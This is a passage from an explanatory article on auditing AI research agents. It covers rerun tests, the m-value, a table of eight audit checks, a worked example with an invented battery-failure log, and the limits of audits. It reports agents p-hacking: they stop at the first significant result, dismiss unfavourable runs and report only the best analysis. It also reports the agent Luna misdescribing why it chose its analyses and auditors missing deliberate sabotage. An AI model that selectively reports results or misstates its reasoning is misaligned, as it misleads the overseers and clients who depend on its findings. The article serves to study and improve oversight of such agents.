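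In the simulated trials, this method reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it took 640 reruns per dataset. With 240 reruns, it detected real effects only 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. It can't correct for a person who rewrites the instructions after seeing the results. It also gives no estimate if no copy chooses the original analysis again, which happened with 19 of 99 datasets.

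Rerunning the agent can also show that its explanation of its choices is unreliable. In an analysis of the immigration data, Luna described its extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But fresh copies of the agent were 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose the same analysis when its result was favourable.

Miao and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the m-value, which measures how unusual a result is among the reasonable analyses that agents produce from the same data. It is twice the share of those analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction. Collecting enough analyses for the immigration question cost about $100. About 12% of those analyses were at least as negative as Luna's result, which gave it an unremarkable m-value of 0.23. The m-value therefore missed the selection that the reruns had detected.

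### What to check

The evidence so far suggests eight checks. In the table, "tested" means someone has measured whether the check helps find or correct errors. "Inferred" means there is good reason to expect the error, but nobody cited here has measured how well the check works in an audit.

| What to check | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Options the agent considered and dropped | The agent may have set aside the right answer without testing it | Partly tested: Luo and colleagues found that logs and code help to expose unsuitable benchmarks |
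| Every run, including failures | One success means less after many failures | Tested by Luo and colleagues |
| Who supplied the first hypothesis | A wrong hint can change what the agent finds or how it reads the evidence | Inferred from experiments with search agents |
| Whether any possible result would have changed the conclusion | A test that the agent can't fail tells it nothing | Inferred from logic |
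| Whether the tools and data could tell the rivals apart | More data won't help if the rivals predict the same results | Inferred from mathematical proofs |
| The stopping rule | An agent that stops at its first success will report more false positives | Inferred from probability theory |
| Whether a fresh start or another order of sources gives the same answer | The answer may depend on chance or on what the agent read first | Fresh starts tested by Gunsilius and colleagues; order of sources inferred |
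| A few randomly chosen tests | The agent may have studied only the cases its theory explains well | Inferred from simulations |

These checks depend on what the log records. *ProbeAudit* (2026) points out that if a log shows only the winning test, an auditor can't tell whether the agent had good evidence for choosing it or was lucky. It recommends that the agent declare its options, budget and measure of usefulness before seeing any results, and that the log record the agent's beliefs, proposed test and costs at each step. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) goes further in an experiment on search agents, recording the probability of every candidate at each round of searching and enough information to replay the choice.

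### Working through an invented log

Suppose a delivery company has 400 electric vans and wants to know why some of their batteries fail early. It tells an agent that it suspects fast charging. The agent reports that fast charging is to blame, because 21 of the 200 vans that use it had early failures, compared with nine of the other 200 (p = 0.02). An auditor goes through the eight checks:

1. The agent listed four possible causes: fast charging, heat, running the battery too low, and a bad batch of batteries. It tested only fast charging.
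2. It ran 12 analyses, using different definitions of early failure and different groups of vans. Eleven were not significant. If fast charging had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the 12 would reach p = 0.02 or lower about 22% of the time.
3. The first hypothesis came from the company, which had offered no evidence for it.
4. The agent's notes dismiss all 11 failures with the words "too few vans". It counted a success in favour of the hypothesis and a failure as nothing, so no result could have changed its mind.
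5. Of the 200 vans that use fast charging, 190 work from hot depots. Of the other 200, 190 work from cool ones. Only the remaining 20 vans can help to separate the effects of charging and heat.
6. The agent had planned 15 analyses of fast charging but stopped at the first significant one.
7. The auditor runs the agent ten more times without mentioning the company's suspicion. Four runs blame fast charging, five blame heat, and one concludes that the data can't settle the matter.
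8. With 15 possible analyses for each of the four causes, 48 of the 60 remain untried. The auditor draws six of these at random, which gives a 91% chance of including at least one about heat. One of the six compares all the vans in hot and cool depots and finds 22 failures against eight (p = 0.008).

Fast charging may still be harmful, but the agent had almost no evidence that could distinguish its effect from that of heat. The company could randomly assign vans in hot depots to fast or slow charging, but it would need about 430 vans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failures from 10% to 5%. Measuring how much capacity each battery has lost would be better, because batteries that haven't failed would also provide useful information.

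### What audits miss and what they cost

A log can't contain an idea that the agent never had. If a faulty software update had damaged the batteries, the eight checks might all miss it. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares 456 agent runs with 152 human papers and reports that agents with similar background information often didn't reach the researchers' key decisions. The agents' alternatives may sometimes have been just as good, but the logs might not show what the agents had overlooked.

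A partial remedy is for the auditor to list possible answers before opening the log, because reading the agent's four causes first may make it harder to think of a fifth. Asking the mechanics who repair the vans might work better, since they may know things that aren't in the data.

An auditor built on the same model as the agent may have the same gaps. All three auditors that missed the deleted warning ran on GPT-5.6-Sol, although the scattered evidence could also explain why they missed it. Using human auditors instead might not solve this, because those in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) did only slightly better than chance at spotting deliberate faults. Shared gaps are less of a problem for checks that need little judgement, such as counting runs, comparing reported numbers with output files and choosing tests with a random-number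 generator.

Full logs also take a long time to read. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that uses an AI system's confidence in each decision to choose which ones an expert should review. The method can keep the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen limit, even if the confidence scores are poor. But the guarantee assumes that the expert is always right. If 10% of errors escape review and the reviewer catches 67% of the rest, as Luo and colleagues' auditor did with best-run reporting, about 40% of all errors will get through.

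Another objection is that preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan before seeing the results, could stop an agent from following up a surprise, even though it would also stop the agent from reporting only its best analysis. If the agent studying the vans had noticed the heat in the depots halfway through, a strict plan would have ruled out its most useful analysis.

A plan can allow changes as long as the agent labels them. The team behind the A/B tests now audits finished sessions for searches and exclusions of this kind, and separates exploratory analysis, which looks for ideas, from confirmatory analysis, which tests them. People often depart from their plans too. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, human teams ran 1.8 times as many analyses as their plans implied, compared with 2.6 times for Claude Code.

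A harder problem is that an agent can finish an analysis in minutes, so a researcher could see the results before registering the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) discusses this problem in studies that use a language model as a research tool, where a researcher can keep rewording the model's instructions until a result is significant, then report only that version. It proposes registering the study for the next model, which the researcher can't yet run.

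An overseer can apply the same idea to ordinary data by withholding some of it from the agent and using it once to test the agent's final hypothesis. But a smaller sample is more likely to miss a real effect. If the true failure rates were 10.5% with fast charging and 4.5% without it, a test on all 400 vans would be significant almost two-thirds of the time, while a test on 200 withheld vans would be significant only a little over a third of the time.
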